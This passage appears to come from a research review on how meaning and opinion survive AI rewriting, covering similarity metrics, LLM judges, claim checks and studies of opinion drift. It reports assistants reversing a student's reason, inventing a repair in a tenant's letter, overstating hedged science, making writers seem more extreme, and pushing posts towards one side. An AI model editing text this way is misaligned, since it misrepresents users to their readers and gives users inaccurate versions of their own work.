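A rewriting program has the whole sentence to work from, so it will rarely lose this much. In the study, reconstructions that kept more facts also generally got higher BERTScores (a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement). But a score of 0.84 doesn't mean that 84% of the content is there. If invented news stories can score 0.80, all the differences that matter to the blogger have to fall between 0.80 and 1.

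### Questions, entailment and model judges

Question-answering measures such as QuestEval generate questions from one text, look for the answers in both, and compare the answers. The question "How many patients did the cuts kill?" has the answer "40" in the original and no answer in the version with "affected", so this approach should detect that the deaths were removed. It should do worse with hedges and attribution, because "The cuts may have killed 40 patients" and "Critics say the cuts killed 40 patients" both give the answer "40". A question such as "Does the writer think the cuts killed anyone?" would separate them, but only if the program generates it.

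Checking entailment in both directions comes closest to the truth test for rewrites. An entailment model estimates whether one sentence, if true, makes another true, makes it false, or leaves it open. The check runs the model twice, swapping the sentences the second time. A faithful rewrite should give entailment in both directions, while a weakened claim should give it only from the original to the rewrite. A rewrite that denies the original claim should give a contradiction, and one that attributes the claim to someone should give no entailment in either direction.

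How well this works depends on the model. "Critics say the ministry's cuts killed 40 patients" contains the accusation word for word, so a model that relies on shared wording might classify the sentence as entailing the accusation. A model might also give too little weight to "reckless", which is part of the original sentence's subject, and accept a rewrite that omits it.

The test would also reject most of the Wikipedia edits that properly neutralize a sentence, because the editors changed what the sentence asserted. A developer who loosens the threshold until useful edits pass will probably also let through some unwanted weakening of claims.

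The last approach is to have a language model rate how well the meaning survived. Pauli and colleagues' prompt gives the model both sentences and the target style, and requests a score from 1 to 5. A capable model should easily spot the denial and the missing deaths. "Contributed to" is harder, because the prompt limits the rating to content "which does not relate to the style". If the target style is "neutral", the model could reasonably treat both "reckless" and "killed" as matters of style. The score therefore depends on how the model handles a question people disagree about, which is whether bias can be removed without changing the claim or is often part of it.

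### The joint score

Researchers who work on detoxification want a rewrite to be inoffensive and readable as well as faithful, so they usually combine three scores into one, called J. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer*, define it as:

> J = average over all rewrites of (non-toxicity × similarity × fluency)

In their definition, each of the three scores is either 0 or 1. J is the share of rewrites that pass all three checks, and a rewrite that fails on content adds nothing to J, however polite it is. Later versions allow any value between 0 and 1, so a gain in politeness can offset a loss of content.

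Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Rewrite | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The ministry's cuts affected patients last winter." | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 |
| "Last winter, the ministry's reckless cuts caused the deaths of 40 patients." | 0.95 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.70 |

The vague version has a clearly higher J, so a program that chose between the two by J would always pick the one that omits the deaths. Its similarity score is higher because it keeps the original word order and replaces or drops only a few words. Its non-toxicity score is also higher, since a classifier may be slightly less sure that a sentence containing "reckless" and "deaths" is non-toxic. With these numbers, the faithful version would need a similarity of at least 0.93 to be chosen.

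J can also improve without getting better at detecting changed claims. When Dementieva and colleagues replaced all three components for Russian, the correlation between J and human ratings rose from 0.11 to 0.48. The correlation for similarity rose only from 0.12 to 0.24, while fluency went from about zero to 0.35, so most of the gain came from components other than similarity. The old similarity score also correlated negatively (−0.32) with people's judgements of whether a rewrite was inoffensive, presumably because the rewrites most like the original still contained the abuse.

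The 2025 competition changed the similarity score again. According to Dang and D'Elia, who entered it, the organizers used this formula:

> similarity = 0.4 × cosine(original, rewrite) + 0.6 × cosine(human rewrite, rewrite)

Comparing a program's rewrite with a human one makes sense when a sentence needs a lot of rewording, since a good rewrite may look very different from the original. But the score then depends more on matching the human rewrite than on preserving what the writer said. If the human editor changed "idiotic" to "not good", a program that weakens the criticism in the same way will score higher than one that keeps it just as strong in polite words.

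After the competition, the organizers rescored all the entries with a language model they had trained on human ratings from the year before. In English, two programs now outscored the human rewrites, with 0.893 and 0.871 against 0.846. In French, the human rewrites, all by one linguist, scored 0.724, while GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt scored 0.865. GPT-4 may be better at this than a careful linguist, but J doesn't show whether it kept more of the content, because the score also includes non-toxicity and fluency. Dang and D'Elia's program, which had picked its answers by their J scores, dropped from first place to third under the new scoring, so some of its lead seems to have depended on the original scoring method.

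### What human raters let through

Researchers judge a measure by comparing it with human ratings, so the instructions to the raters matter a great deal. Dementieva and colleagues told raters to mark a rewrite as "matching" if it fully preserved the content, but to allow changes in meaning that detoxification makes inevitable, such as "idiot" becoming "person" or "individual".

Ignoring the insult is harmless in "Some idiot stole my bike", where the claim is about the theft. But it would also mean that "My doctor is an idiot" and "My doctor is a person" count as having the same content. I suspect few raters would accept that, but many cases fall between these two. One of the programs in the study changed "cretins like this rarely care about facts" to "People like this rarely care about facts", which removes an opinion about these people's intelligence. Another changed a Russian comment asking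 how anyone could nominate "such a freak" as a deputy into a question about how anyone could nominate "her". The new question still sounds critical but doesn't indicate what the objection is.

Under the same instructions, other losses count as changes in meaning. For example, "I want to eat" is treated as different from "I want to eat and sleep" because part of the sense is missing. A rater following the instructions would therefore reject a rewrite that dropped a harmless detail about sleeping but accept one that dropped a harsh judgement, as long as the offensive word expressed that judgement.

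Pauli and colleagues make a similar exception when they ask raters to check that a rewrite has not dropped, invented or confused any facts, "except where necessary to achieve the requested change". A language model rated the French pairs from the 2025 competition on a scale with a category for "reduced emotional intensity", separate from lost content, and put 24.3% of the human rewrites in it. The model could easily put a change from "killed" to "contributed to" in that category too, even though it changes what the sentence claims.

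Raters also disagree with one another, most of all about hedges. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that people often can't agree on whether a rewritten scientific claim has kept its meaning, even though the model that rewrote it was told to keep it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 129 people which of two texts expressed more certainty. Agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pauli and colleagues' raters reached 0.77 on the same scale when they judged content in rewrites with deliberate mistakes. Some of that gap comes from the test texts, since obvious mistakes are easy to agree about. But because human ratings of hedges are so noisy, a measure can match human ratings closely on missing facts while nobody knows how well it does on hedges.

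### A test with planted errors

Similarity scores that ignore the purpose of a rewrite had matched human ratings about as well as language models did. This puzzled Pauli and colleagues, because in theory such a score can't separate a change of style from a mistake in the content, since both make the texts less alike. They suspected that the texts people had used to test the scores helped explain the result.

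They therefore built a test set of 500 rewrites. For each original sentence they made two versions. One changed the style a lot and kept the content. The other stayed close to the original wording but contained an error, such as a swapped name, a missing detail or an invented one. For example, the original "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" had to become more positive:

- "The Great Presidents of China and Brazilian strengthen important ties over lunch."
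- "The President of China enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady."

The second is closer in wording but has the wrong guest. The researchers wrote 100 of the rewrites. Fifty made headlines more positive or negative, and 50 detoxified sentences from ParaDetox. GPT-4o-mini wrote the other 400, which made headlines catchier, emails more polite, requests more persuasive and informal sentences more formal. Three people rated each rewrite.

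The researchers tested eight measures. Besides those already described, they included BLEURT, a language model that had learned to predict human ratings of similarity, and a new measure of their own. Their measure uses the probability that a language model gives to each word of the rewrite under three different instructions, which are to rewrite the original in the requested style, to paraphrase it, and to repeat it:

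> C = average over all words of log(max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat))

The measure counts a word as faithful if it is likely under any of the three instructions. If a word is unlikely under all of them, the program probably introduced it by mistake. "First lady" should score badly here, since neither a cheerful style nor a paraphrase would call for it. Because C averages the logarithms of the word probabilities, one bad word has a large effect. In a ten-word sentence where every word has a probability of 0.8, C is −0.22, but if one of those probabilities falls to 0.01, C drops to −0.66. This makes the measure better suited to catching a stray "not" than BERTScore, where the other nine words would keep the score high.

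The table gives the correlation between each measure and the human ratings of content. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means the measure tends to give higher scores to rewrites that people rated lower.

| Measure | Ordinary program outputs (average) | Planted errors, all 500 | Planted errors, detoxification only |
|---|---|---|---|
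| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| METEOR | 0.56 | −0.07 | −0.40 |
| Cosine | 0.62 | 0.01 | −0.13 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Likelihood measure (larger version) | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 as judge | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On ordinary outputs from rewriting programs, BERTScore did best, and the language model had no advantage. On the planted errors, BERTScore and cosine were close to useless, BLEU was slightly worse than useless, and the language model was far ahead. (The paper calls it the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in the main text, but its appendix names the version with 8 billion, so it isn't clear how large a model this takes.)

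The test pairs were designed so that the version with the planted error stayed closer to the original. Any measure that rewards closeness therefore had to do badly. BLEU's result of −0.17 doesn't show how it usually performs, but it does show that the good results on ordinary outputs depended on something other than detecting mistakes.

The language model's 0.82 also has limits. The mistakes in that test were wrong names, lost details and invented content, which a careful reader spots at once. None of these categories specifically covers hedges or attributions. On an older set of restaurant and business reviews rewritten to be more positive or negative, the model's correlation with human ratings was only 0.36, and it fell to 0.17 with a differently worded prompt.

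The likelihood measure has a problem specific to neutralization. It counts any wording as faithful if a language model would be likely to write it when asked for the requested style. If language models tend to add "critics say" or "contributed to" when asked for neutral text, the measure accepts those additions. The more common a distortion is, the less the measure would penalize it.

### Why a benchmark in nine languages came out differently

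A second large comparison from the same year favoured embeddings in six of nine languages. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) used about 16,600 rewrites from the 20 entries in the 2024 detoxification competition. Native speakers of the nine languages had judged, yes or no, whether each rewrite preserved the meaning. The paper compared six language models, among them DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini, with the weighted cosine that the 2025 competition later used. The cosine matched the human judgements better than all six models in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German, Hindi and Ukrainian, but not in English, Russian or Spanish.

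Protasov and colleagues suggest that embeddings do well at judging content similarity because the task is simply to match meanings, but Pauli and colleagues' results suggest a different explanation. The nine-language benchmark consists of real outputs from 2024, when programs that strayed far from the original often lost its meaning too, while those that changed a word or two mostly kept it. A measure could therefore do well on the benchmark by rewarding closeness to the original wording. This is consistent with Pauli and colleagues' own comparison, in which BERTScore led on ordinary outputs but collapsed when the mistakes were in the version closer to the original.

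Other differences between the studies also matter. The weighted cosine used a human rewrite. Language models may also be weaker judges in Amharic than in English, the language Pauli and colleagues tested, though that seems less likely to explain the German and Chinese results. With yes-or-no labels, a measure gets no credit for detecting a slightly weakened claim that the rater let pass.

In five of the languages, the plain cosine similarity between the original and the rewrite matched the human labels better than the version that also used human rewrites. This surprised Protasov and colleagues, who think raters may have preferred rewrites that stuck to the original wording over equally accurate ones that didn't. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on human judgements of 14 of the competition entries, and it came first or close to first in nearly every language on the other six. It had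 presumably learned the raters' standards, including any losses of meaning they were willing to overlook.

I would give more weight to the planted errors when judging whether a measure detects changed claims. The tenant's landlord will easily notice a clumsy letter that has lost its meaning, but nobody may notice a single wrong verb in a fluent one. Treating few changed words as a sign of preserved meaning is also likely to become less reliable as models improve. In GPT-5's Modern Standard Arabic rewrites, the two were already no longer linked.

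### Checking claim by claim

All these measures produce one number for a whole sentence or text. The alternative is to break the original into separate claims and look for each in the rewrite, as Zou and colleagues did for their reconstructed news stories. They first listed three to five facts for each text, working only from the original so that the list couldn't favour any particular reconstruction. A rater then labelled each fact as preserved, distorted (present but with the wrong name, number or relation) or missing. The rater also noted whether the new text contained any specific claim with no basis in the original.

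For the hospital sentence, the result might look like this:

| Claim in the original | "contributed to the deaths of" | "affected patients" |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry made cuts | Preserved | Preserved |
| The cuts were reckless | Missing | Missing |
| 40 patients died | Preserved | Missing |
| The cuts caused the deaths | Distorted | Missing |
| This happened last winter | Preserved | Preserved |

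This is much more useful to the blogger than a similarity of 0.88, because it shows which claims the rewrite dropped. The overall score is less trustworthy, because it depends on how someone lists the claims. The first rewrite preserves three out of five claims here, but it would preserve three out of four if whoever made the list had overlooked "reckless", and none out of one if they had recorded the whole accusation as a single claim.

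People find even this procedure difficult. Agreement among Zou and colleagues' four annotators ranged from 0.40 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect, mostly because they differed over what was distorted and what was missing. To cover more texts, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 label about 25,000 facts each. The two models agreed with the human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but agreed with each other far more, at 0.82. The models may have applied the instructions more consistently, or they may have made the same mistakes.

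The models were less consistent about invented claims. With some deletion methods, when only a tenth of the text remained, Claude found invented claims in about 30% of the reconstructions and GPT-5.6 in about 70%. The models also refused to label eight of some 5,000 items on safety grounds. These items were BBC news stories, and a model checking abusive posts would presumably refuse more often.

The cost of checking depends on who does it. Pauli and colleagues expected a paid worker to rate 100 rewrites in 35 minutes, or 21 seconds each, and paid an average of £16.20 an hour. At that speed and pay, a platform that rewrites 100,000 posts a day would need almost 600 hours of work and about £9,500 a day to have each post rated once. That would give each post only a general mark, and listing its claims and checking them one at a time would take several times as long. A language model could do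 this with two extra requests per post, one to list the claims and one to label them. That is practical for a letter or an encyclopedia article, but it would delay a live chat.

Hedges cause problems at both stages. The person or model making the list may drop them, recording "the compound may slow corrosion" as "the compound slows corrosion". A rewrite that deletes "may" then matches the list perfectly, and one that keeps it looks distorted. If the list does include the hedge, the rater has to decide how to rate a rewrite that gets the compound and effect right but the degree of certainty wrong. Zou and colleagues' definition of "distorted" doesn't clearly cover that case.

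Belem and colleagues count "there is evidence to suggest that X may cause Y" and "we conclude that X causes Y" as having the same meaning but different certainty, so a check on meaning alone would miss the change. Earlier programs scored the certainty of each text independently. When Belem and colleagues introduced changes in certainty, these programs did not detect them reliably, because they gave nearly everything a high score and so could not distinguish fairly sure from very sure.

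The researchers got better results by showing GPT-5.4 mini both texts, without saying which was the original, and asking which sounded more certain. They asked twice, with the order reversed, and treated the pair as a tie if the two answers disagreed. On 240 pairs that people had also compared, the model's answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human opinion, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The model is therefore a better guide than a typical reader to how most readers will interpret a hedge, but it still misses a good deal. A developer could run this comparison alongside the list of claims with one or two more requests per text.

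A list of claims can easily omit presuppositions, because the writer never states them as separate facts. Someone listing the claims in "McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician" might write only that a person or report had made this charge, and a rewrite that replaced "exposed as" with "described as" would then pass. One remedy is to apply the negation test while making the list and add whatever each sentence takes for granted, such as that the ministry's cuts were reckless.

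A checker also has to list what the rewrite presupposes and look for each item in the original. When the assistant turned the tenant's complaint into a thank-you letter, looking for the complaint's claims in the letter would have caught the missing accusation, but not necessarily the invented repair.

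## Whether general writing assistants shift opinions when asked only to edit

A directional shift is a change in expressed opinion that goes the same way across many rewritten texts. Unlike random mistakes, which roughly cancel out over a large number of texts, a directional shift could change what a whole population appears to think. Checking one tenant's letter claim by claim could catch an invented repair, but it couldn't show whether the same assistant makes thousands of other tenants sound grateful too.

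### Essays about money

For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay answering "Does money lead to happiness?" They assigned 45 at random to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o-mini, to use however they liked. In the second group, 28 had the model write little or nothing, and 27 had it generate a large part of the essay.

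GPT-4o then labelled each essay as arguing for, arguing against or staying neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in every 100 essays from the group without AI had been neutral, about 51 in every 100 from the heavy users would have been. The heavy users also felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else.

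Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the generated essays failed to convey what people thought. The design can't quite establish this, because the researchers randomly assigned access to the model but participants chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no firm view about money may be more inclined to let a model do the writing, and would probably have written a neutral essay anyway. The questionnaire before the task asked about AI and writing habits, not money, so there is no record of what anyone believed beforehand. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would have avoided the self-selection problem, but would also have diluted any effect of heavy use.

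GPT-4o's labels are uncertain too. One participant who wrote without AI argued that money brings happiness only when it pays for real needs such as food and medical care. A reader could call that essay a qualified yes or a neutral answer, but GPT-4o had to give it a single label.

The lighter users wrote essays that resembled those of the group without AI, which suggests that asking a model for information or advice is fairly safe. Doing so may still affect individual claims. One participant wrote in a draft that, in certain respects, "money is not needed for happiness", but after two rounds of advice from the model, wrote in the final essay that it was "not strictly necessary".

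### Finished essays and grammar checks

The heavy users had asked for much more than editing. To test editing alone, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their essays after an expert commented on them, so the researchers could compare those revisions with ones by GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

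In one essay, a student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to revise the essay for grammar, changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The new sentence is grammatical, but it presents a reason for adopting the cars as a reason not to. The model also deleted "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

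Negation may have contributed to this mistake. *Stance Drift* (2026), which tested whether language models preserve people's positions, reports that the models sometimes reversed a position when the proposition contained a negative. Reversals also often occurred with propositions containing words such as "ban", perhaps because someone who opposes a ban favours whatever it would prohibit. Models also sometimes treated a cautiously worded argument for a proposal as an argument against it. Writers who concede a point to the other side may therefore be more likely to have their position reversed.

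General instructions to revise an essay could produce less obvious changes. Another student listed four objections to self-driving cars, including harm to other industries, before concluding in favour of them. GPT-5 mini kept the conclusion but reduced the objections to an acknowledgement that the technology was imperfect and needed development and regulation. It also wrote that "a careful assessment" showed that the benefits were greater than the risks, although the student had only weighed some arguments.

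Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models frequently changed students' conclusions, and that the edits tended to favour self-driving cars. They give examples but no count, so we don't know how many of the 86 conclusions changed. They did measure how far each essay's embedding moved. The students' own revisions moved the embeddings slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. But embeddings reflect style as well as content, so if a model made every essay more formal, the embeddings would all move in a similar direction even if no conclusion changed.

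The instructions also make ordinary editing look worse than it is. The researchers' "minimal" prompt told the models to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which invites changes to every sentence. The grammar prompt asked only for grammar edits, but in the main tests the models also received the expert's comments, many of which were about the essay's claims and evidence. A model given a request for better evidence might reasonably have added some.

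Without those comments, grammar edits moved the essays only about a third as far. In that condition, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved them about a fifth as far as its rewrites to a similar length did, and Gemini's moved them about a ninth as far. A tenant who asks only for the English in a letter to be corrected is therefore probably much safer than one who asks for a rewrite. But the average distance over whole essays is a poor measure of the risk that an edit will reverse a single reason.

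### Less angry and more certain

Abdulhai and colleagues counted words from a standard list of emotional vocabulary and found that the models' general revisions contained more emotional words, which suggests that assistants don't simply soften everything. The models increased positive words by 37% to 54%, words associated with trust by 17% to 53%, and negative words by 24% to 38%. The students' own revisions typically changed each category by less than 5%.

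Counting emotional words measures emotion only roughly, because "risk" counts as negative even in a dry sentence about insurance. The models also removed 40% to 60% of the pronouns and many words such as "the" and "this", which would raise the share of emotional words even if the models had added none. This probably explains only part of the increase, since positive words rose more than negative ones.

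Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, relied on readers instead. They asked 1,501 people in Britain each to rate their agreement with a political proposal, list their reasons and write a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then produced another paragraph from the rating, the list or the person's own paragraph, and the person could edit the result until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

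The AI-assisted writers came across as 3.7 points less angry and 3.5 points less disgusted, on a 100-point scale, than they did in their own words. But they also seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident. A moderator who judged these paragraphs by their anger would have thought them milder than the originals, even though the opinions seemed stronger.

These figures combine all the ways of using the model, and editing did less damage than writing from notes. Averaged across the 20 qualities that readers rated on the 100-point scale, the difference between the writer's own paragraph and the AI version was:

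| What the model received | Average difference in readers' ratings |
|---|---|
| A number showing agreement with the proposal | 10.5 |
| A list of reasons | 10.2 |
| The writer's own paragraph, to "improve" | 6.0 |
| The writer's own paragraph, to "rewrite" | 4.8 |

The last two rows are the closest to editing, and even a request to rewrite produced almost half the difference that a bare number did. Some of that difference was probably welcome, since the 20 qualities include clarity as well as confidence and anger.

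Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, mostly in minor ways, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Just over half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. This is a reasonable challenge to the idea of distortion, because people often know what they think but struggle to express it. A hesitant writer may sound unsure only because they can't find the words. The least confident-sounding writers did change the most, gaining about 18 points for confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than three.

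However, Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers to describe themselves on the same questions, and found that AI assistance made readers' impressions less accurate. If the models had mainly been helping people say what they meant, accuracy should have improved. Most writers also said they did not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. The writers may have accepted the paragraphs because they liked the prose, without noticing that it made their views seem stronger.

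### Emails, scientific papers and personal stories

The direction of a shift seems to depend on the kind of text. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) examines emails by players who had sometimes grown annoyed after repeated failures. The emails varied a good deal, and some were curt or dismissive. When a model rewrote them, they became formal and empathetic, and the emails furthest from that style changed the most. The change in tone probably helped some of them succeed. It also resembles the change to the tenant's complaint, which became a thank-you letter because courtesy is normal in that kind of writing.

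Edits to scientific prose shifted it the other way, toward overstatement. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a test in which two models received properly hedged paragraphs and the data behind the numbers, with an instruction to make the paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". In all 45 cases, the revision strengthened claims, removed hedges or added something the data did not support. GPT-4o-mini added 54 superlatives.

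A user who asks for "compelling" writing is arguably asking for stronger claims, just as one who asks for "professional" writing is asking for milder ones. But no scientist who asks for a compelling paragraph wants it to contradict their own data.

*Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that models rewriting personal stories removed contractions and first-person words and made the narration more distant. They also used fewer causal words, such as "because". If someone writes "I left because he threatened me" and the model changes "because" to "after", the writer no longer gives the threat as the reason. The changes went in the same direction whether the models were told to "improve" the text or just to "rewrite" it. Asking them to preserve the writer's voice made the changes smaller but mostly didn't alter their direction.

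The stakes are higher in reviews of scientific papers, although the evidence there concerns writing more than editing. Abdulhai and colleagues took about 9,000 papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, each with one review that a detector had classified as entirely human and another it had classified as entirely machine-written. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average score was 4.43 in the machine-written reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. The difference is 0.3 points, although the paper's abstract calls it "a full point". Complaints about a lack of clarity were less than half as common in the machine-written reviews, and praise for reproducibility was more than twice as common.

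*Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about clarity. Its AI-assisted reviews mentioned clarity and soundness more often than other reviews did, and originality less often. The conclusions may differ because a person who uses AI to help write a review still chooses many of the criticisms, whereas a fully generated review may contain none of the reviewer's own. Neither comparison shows what a particular reviewer thought before using AI. Reviewers who have AI write the whole review may also read the paper least carefully, and they might have given different scores from other reviewers even without AI.

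### Posts on 13 contested topics

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested editing on a wider range of political questions in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. In their hypothetical example, a user writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalizing education, and a model returns "Let's embrace the potential of AI". The edit turns a hedged prediction about usefulness into advocacy. LinkedIn offered to improve users' posts for more than two years before discontinuing the feature in 2026.

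The researchers used nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families, all open except GPT-5.6 Luna. The texts came from two existing collections covering 13 topics, including abortion, gun control, the death penalty, nuclear energy and school uniforms. One collection contained single-sentence arguments, which the models turned into posts. The other contained real Twitter posts, and the researchers had the models improve them, make them more engaging or polish them. They gave the models a standing instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

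Tsirtsis and colleagues scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They built five classifiers for each topic, each with a different embedding model. Each classifier compared a text's embedding with the average embedding of human texts in favour and the average of those against, and the final score was a weighted average of the five classifiers' scores. The combined classifiers identified the correct side for about 87% of the Twitter posts, with accuracy ranging from 82% for feminism to 92% for climate change.

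The shift is the edited post's score minus the original's. The main analysis left out posts whose original versions the classifiers had misread. It also left out edits that switched a post to the opposite side, because users would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicted their own view. Including these edits gave similar results.

Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, shifted opinions on every topic in the Twitter collection. It moved them towards "in favour" on abortion, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards "against" on atheism. The other models mostly shifted opinions in similar ways, though a few of their shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. Across the wider set of topics, the models also tended to shift opinions in favour of gun control.

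Partisan bias alone doesn't explain why a model would make people sound more favorable to both Clinton and Trump. Some of the shift may come from the cheerful, encouraging style that assistants use for social media, which would fit the increase in positive words in the student essays. Atheism might be an exception because many posts against it praise religion, so warmer wording could make them look more religious. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not test this explanation.

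To test whether models were passing on their own opinions, the researchers asked each model to write a statement about each topic, scored it in the same way as the posts, and compared the score with the shift the model introduced when editing. The correlation was 0.41, so models tended to push posts towards views they expressed, but this accounts for only about a sixth of the variation. On atheism, the models expressed a favourable opinion and still edited posts against it. A company that tests only the political opinions its model expresses could easily miss how the model changes the opinions in other people's posts.

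Instructions can also create or reverse a shift. When the researchers put a conservative viewpoint in the model's instructions, its tendency to favour abortion weakened, then reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. The scores therefore probably reflect opinion as well as style.

A single line in a real product's instructions had a similar effect. X's "Explain this post" feature uses Grok to add context to a post without rewriting it. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature and ran it on 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them. Grok's comments supported the post's position more often when the post opposed abortion rights, by an estimated 24 percentage points. The imbalance was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed a guideline instructing Grok to provide "truthful and based insights" and challenge mainstream narratives if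 necessary.

### Towards the middle or to one side

The neutral essays about money and the posts about Clinton and Trump show different kinds of shift. An editor can pull everyone towards the middle, push everyone to one side, or push people further out in whichever direction they already lean. These can also occur together. Here are some invented edits to two posts, one mostly against a proposal (0.20) and the other mostly in favour (0.80), where x is the original score:

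| Kind of edit | Rule | Post at 0.20 | Post at 0.80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the middle | 0.9x + 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| To one side | x + 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Outwards | 1.2x − 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Towards the middle and to one side | 0.9x + 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The edit in the first row makes both writers more moderate and the edit in the third row makes both more extreme, but neither changes the average, so looking only at averages would miss both. Tsirtsis and colleagues drew roughly equal numbers of posts from each side, so a pure pull towards the middle should mostly have cancelled out. The shifts they found are therefore better evidence of a push to one side than the essays about money are.

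The increase in extremity that Röttger and colleagues found corresponds to the third row. A difference in tasks may explain why the essay experiment found a rise in neutral essays instead. In the Röttger study, the model had the writer's position, usually with reasons, so it could argue the case more forcefully. Many heavy users in the essay experiment probably told the model less about their views, and a model given only a question may well discuss both sides.

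### How a small shift could grow in a network

A shift of 0.02 would be almost impossible to notice in one post. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model of a social network to work out what might happen if people kept reading each other's edited posts. In the original version of this model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, people repeatedly combine the opinion they started with and the opinions of those around them. The new version puts an AI editor between them:

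> new opinion = λ × (starting opinion) + (1 − λ) × (average of neighbours' opinions after editing)

The number λ measures stubbornness. At 1, a person ignores everybody else, and at 0 they forget what they originally thought.

Suppose that everyone has a stubbornness of 0.2, that each person has as much influence on others as others have on them, and that the average opinion starts at 0.50. The AI edits every post using the rule in the last row of the table, f(x) = 0.9x + 0.07. A single edit moves an opinion of 0.50 to 0.52. The population's average then changes like this:

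> new average = 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × (0.9 × old average + 0.07)

After one round, the average is 0.516, which is lower than 0.52 because people still give some weight to their starting opinions. In the second round, people who have already moved write new posts and the AI moves those too, so the average reaches 0.528. It reaches 0.536 in the third. The increases get smaller, and the average settles near 0.557, where the formula's output equals its input.

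The final shift is therefore about 0.057, nearly three times the effect of a single edit. For a population like this one, the general result is:

> final shift = (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × (shift from a single edit)

Here m is the number that multiplies x in the editing rule, so m is 0.9. The fraction is 0.8 ÷ 0.28, or about 2.86, and multiplying it by 0.02 gives 0.057. The effect is smaller when people are more stubborn. If λ is 0.5, the fraction falls to 0.91 and the average moves by 0.018, slightly less than it would from a single edit.

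Pulling posts towards the middle can also move the average if most people start on one side. Under the rule 0.9x + 0.05, an average that starts at 0.50 stays there. But if the average starts at 0.30, one edit raises it to 0.32, and over time it settles at about 0.357. An assistant that only made people's posts more moderate would still help the minority view on any question where the public leaned heavily one way.

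The researchers also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with editing rules estimated from Gemma's edits. When 60% of the users had AI edit their posts, the average opinion on abortion moved in the direction of Gemma's edits, by up to 8.9 times the shift from a single edit. That was the largest ratio across many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinion, and a ratio can be large because the single-edit shift was small.

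These results depend on assumptions that the simulations didn't test. The simulations assume that the chosen users have AI edit every post, that their neighbours take the edited opinion at face value, and that nobody loses interest in abortion as a topic or changes their mind because of the news. People may also discount posts that sound like AI.

Röttger and colleagues tested one of the links in an experiment with almost 8,000 people. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.87 points for the paragraphs that AI had changed most, and it was not significant for those it had changed least. But the models had written these paragraphs from lists of reasons instead of editing finished prose, and the experiment covered only a single reading, whereas the network model depends on the effect continuing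 round after round.

### Evidence that the content survives

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) report a much more reassuring result about meaning, finding that models kept the core content when they polished or rewrote a text. Across the more than 880,000 texts they studied, AI use did go along with more uniform writing. Rewriting reduced variation in the complexity of people's writing by 21% to 50% where the reduction was statistically significant.

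Nearly 780,000 of the 880,000 texts were stories, news articles and scientific abstracts that the researchers used to track changes in style over time. These had no original and rewritten versions to compare, so they can't show whether rewriting changes meaning. The finding about content comes from about 10,400 original texts that GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote. The researchers compared the embeddings of the originals and the rewrites, and 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also read 20 pairs and rated them 2.97 out of 3 on average.

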